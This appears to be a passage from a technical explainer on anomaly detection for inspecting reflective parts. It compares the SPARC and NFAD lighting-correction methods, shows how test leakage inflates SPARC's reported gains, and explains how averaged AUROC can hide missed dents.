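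The pictures are real, so they can contain real highlights, which NFAD's altered images cannot. But SPARC removes only what varies among the pictures. If a new lamp puts an identical highlight in the same new place on all eight handles, the highlight becomes part of the mean and not of V, so it still differs from everything in the old training images. Adding the eight pictures to the memory bank would handle that case more directly. SPARC also needs every part to lie in the same position, because it corrects each place separately.

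The main test used MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD. Averaged over seven detectors, AUROC rose by 13.8 points and AU-PRO by 3.5. On two datasets without deliberate changes in conditions, the effects were small and mixed.

But the headline gain on MVTec AD 2 depends on which parts the test includes. The eight calibration pictures came from the good test images, so photographs of the same good parts under other lights stayed in the test. When Han and colleagues removed every photograph of those scenes, most of the gain disappeared:

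| Detector | MVTec AD 2, same parts allowed | MVTec AD 2, new parts only | AeBAD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | +14.8 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |
| PaDiM | +21.7 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| SPADE | +17.2 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +0.5 |
| AnomalyDINO | +10.3 | +0.7 | +1.8 | −1.6 |
| SubspaceAD | +14.9 | +5.4 | +14.5 | +0.1 |
| WinCLIP | +16.4 | −0.7 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| MuSc | +33.1 | +0.3 | +8.2 | −1.4 |

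The figures are percentage-point changes in AUROC. On MVTec AD 2, the average gain fell from about 18 points to less than 2. PatchCore's AUROC without SPARC was almost the same in both tests, 68.7% and 68.3%, so the drop was not simply due to a harder second test. SPARC had probably learned how those particular good parts differ from one another, which made further photographs of them look normal. A factory inspects each handle once, so the column for new parts is the better guide. SubspaceAD, which describes good patches by their main directions of variation, kept a useful gain on new parts and also did much better on the blades.

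The calibration pictures have to show good parts under the new conditions. When the pictures came from the original training images instead, the average gain disappeared. In the test that allowed the same parts, replacing one of the eight pictures with one of a defective part reduced PatchCore's gain from 14.8 to 11.7 points, and replacing four turned it into a loss of 1.7 points.

### Whether insensitivity hides dents

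A network that ignores reflections might stop rejecting good handles but also pass dented ones, because a reflection can be the only visible sign of a shallow dent.

Measurements from both methods support part of this objection, since real defects also overlap with the nuisance directions, though less than the dent in the invented example. On the AeBAD blades, 42% of the squared length of the residual at defective patches lay along NFAD's 32 nuisance directions. The share was also 42% at normal patches, while 32 random directions would have captured about 4%. For the direction that separates the average defective patch from the average normal one, the share was 58%. SPARC's seven directions overlapped less with the defects, but on MVTec AD 2 they still contained 12% of the squared length of the features at defective patches, measured from the calibration mean, compared with less than 0.5%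 for seven random directions.

Cao and colleagues reply that the projection shrinks the residuals of normal and defective patches by similar proportions. Under changed lighting, the defective residuals were 1.85 times as large as the normal ones before the projection and 1.81 times as large afterwards. The ranking of images mostly stayed the same, and the changes improved the AUROC on balance. Han and colleagues found that SPARC widened the average gap between defective and normal patches by 52% on MVTec AD 2 and 13% on AeBAD. They acknowledge that SPARC can do harm when differences among the calibration images resemble a defect.

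These replies concern averages, and a loss on one kind of defect can disappear in an average. The AUROC over all defective parts is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of defect, weighted by how many parts have it. Suppose 10% of the defective handles have dents and the rest have scratches or stains:

| | AUROC, dents | AUROC, other defects | AUROC, all defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 90% | 85% | 85.5% |
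| After the correction | 60% | 90% | 87.0% |

The overall AUROC rises although the detector can now barely recognise a dent. The defects on the AeBAD blades are ablation, breakdown, fractures and grooves, so NFAD's result there is weak evidence of how well it detects shallow dents in a mirror-like surface. Neither method's evaluation includes the share of defects missed at a fixed threshold.

The network should ignore where a smooth highlight falls, unless the part's shape could not produce one there, and should still detect highlights that are broken or bent. Training on dented and good handles under the same lamp positions encourages this, because highlights then appear in both classes and differ only in shape. An attribution penalty applied only outside the dent's outline has a similar aim. Removing a fixed set of feature directions is cruder because it discards everything along them,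 whether it came from a lamp or a dent.

Before installing a correction, engineers can measure whether it makes the detector miss more dents. They need handles with confirmed dents and good handles, all photographed under both the old and the new lighting. For each version of the detector, they set the threshold so that it rejects 1% of the good handles, then count the dented handles that pass. They have to count dents separately from other defects and, if possible, shallow dents separately from deep ones.

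If too many dents pass, NFAD's strength can be adjusted. On the blades, increasing the number of directions from 8 to 32 for each kind of alteration improved the decisions (AUROC rose from 89.8% to 91.4%) but made the defect outlines slightly worse (AU-PRO fell from 91.1% to 90.0%). Another option is to run the original detector alongside the corrected one and reject a part if either flags it, but this brings back the false rejects on highlights. Giving the network a slope map from deflectometry instead of an ordinary picture avoids the trade-off between missed dents and false rejects.
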